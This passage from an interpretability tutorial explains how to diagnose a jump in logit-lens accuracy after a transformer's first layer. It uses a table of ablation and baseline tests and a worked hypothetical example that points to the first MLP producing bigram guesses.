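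|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verify the labels | Jump stays | Jump stays | Jump stays | Jump stays | Scoring error: jump moves or disappears |
| Exclude the input token | Mostly stays | Mostly stays | Mostly stays | Shrinks a lot | Shifted labels: accuracy collapses |
| Subtract the frequency baseline | Mostly stays | Mostly disappears | Mostly stays | No clear prediction | Disappears if the lens adds only a constant |
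| Compare with bigrams | Most new correct guesses match | Matches are mainly common tokens | Many don't match | No clear prediction | No clear prediction |
| Replace the earlier text | Little change | Little change | Shrinks a lot | Little change | Little change |
| Change the lens | Shrinks if the lens learns bigrams | Depends on the lens's bias | Stays if both lenses can decode it | Shrinks under a trained lens | Lens error: large change |
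| Average the MLP output | Shrinks a lot | Mostly stays | May shrink | Depends on what outweighs the embedding | Stays if the lens supplies the guess |
| Average the attention output | Little change | Mostly stays | Shrinks a lot | Depends on what outweighs the embedding | Stays if the lens supplies the guess |

### A hypothetical curve

Suppose a 24-layer model with tied weights has a logit-lens accuracy of 1% at the embedding output, 12% after the first layer, 13% after the second and 40% at the end. The last value matches the model's real accuracy, and the labels are correct. Every row below except the first excludes the input token from the ranking.

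| Test | Before the first layer | After the first layer | Jump in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original curve | 1% | 12% | 11 |
| Input token excluded | 4% | 12% | 8 |
| Frequency baseline subtracted | 3% | 9% | 6 |
| Earlier text replaced | 4% | 11% | 7 |
| Tuned lens | 7% | 13% | 6 |
| MLP output averaged | 4% | 5% | 1 |
| Attention output averaged | 4% | 11% | 7 |

Excluding the input token removes 3 of the jump's 11 points, so part of the jump comes from embedding geometry. The frequency baseline after the first layer is 3%. If the lens predicts "the" at 40% of positions and "the" makes up 5% of the text, that word alone accounts for 2 of those 3 points. Subtracting the baselines leaves a jump of 6 points, so common tokens aren't the main cause.

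Replacing the earlier text shrinks the 8-point jump by only 1 point, as does averaging the attention output, while averaging the MLP output shrinks it by 7. If 80% of the newly correct tokens also match a bigram table, the best explanation is that the first MLP turns the current token into a bigram guess. The smaller jump under the tuned lens fits this explanation, because a trained lens can do some of that conversion at the embedding output.

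The reductions don't have to add up to 11 points, because one correct guess can depend on several things at once. "York" may rank first only because the MLP both promotes it and demotes "New".

A different result in one row could change the diagnosis. If accuracy had stayed at 11% when the MLP output was replaced with its average, a constant vector could have produced most of the jump, and a bigram table in the MLP would be a poor explanation. If the tuned lens had scored 12% before the first layer and 13% after it, an affine map could already have extracted the information before that layer, and the layer would mainly have changed the information's format.
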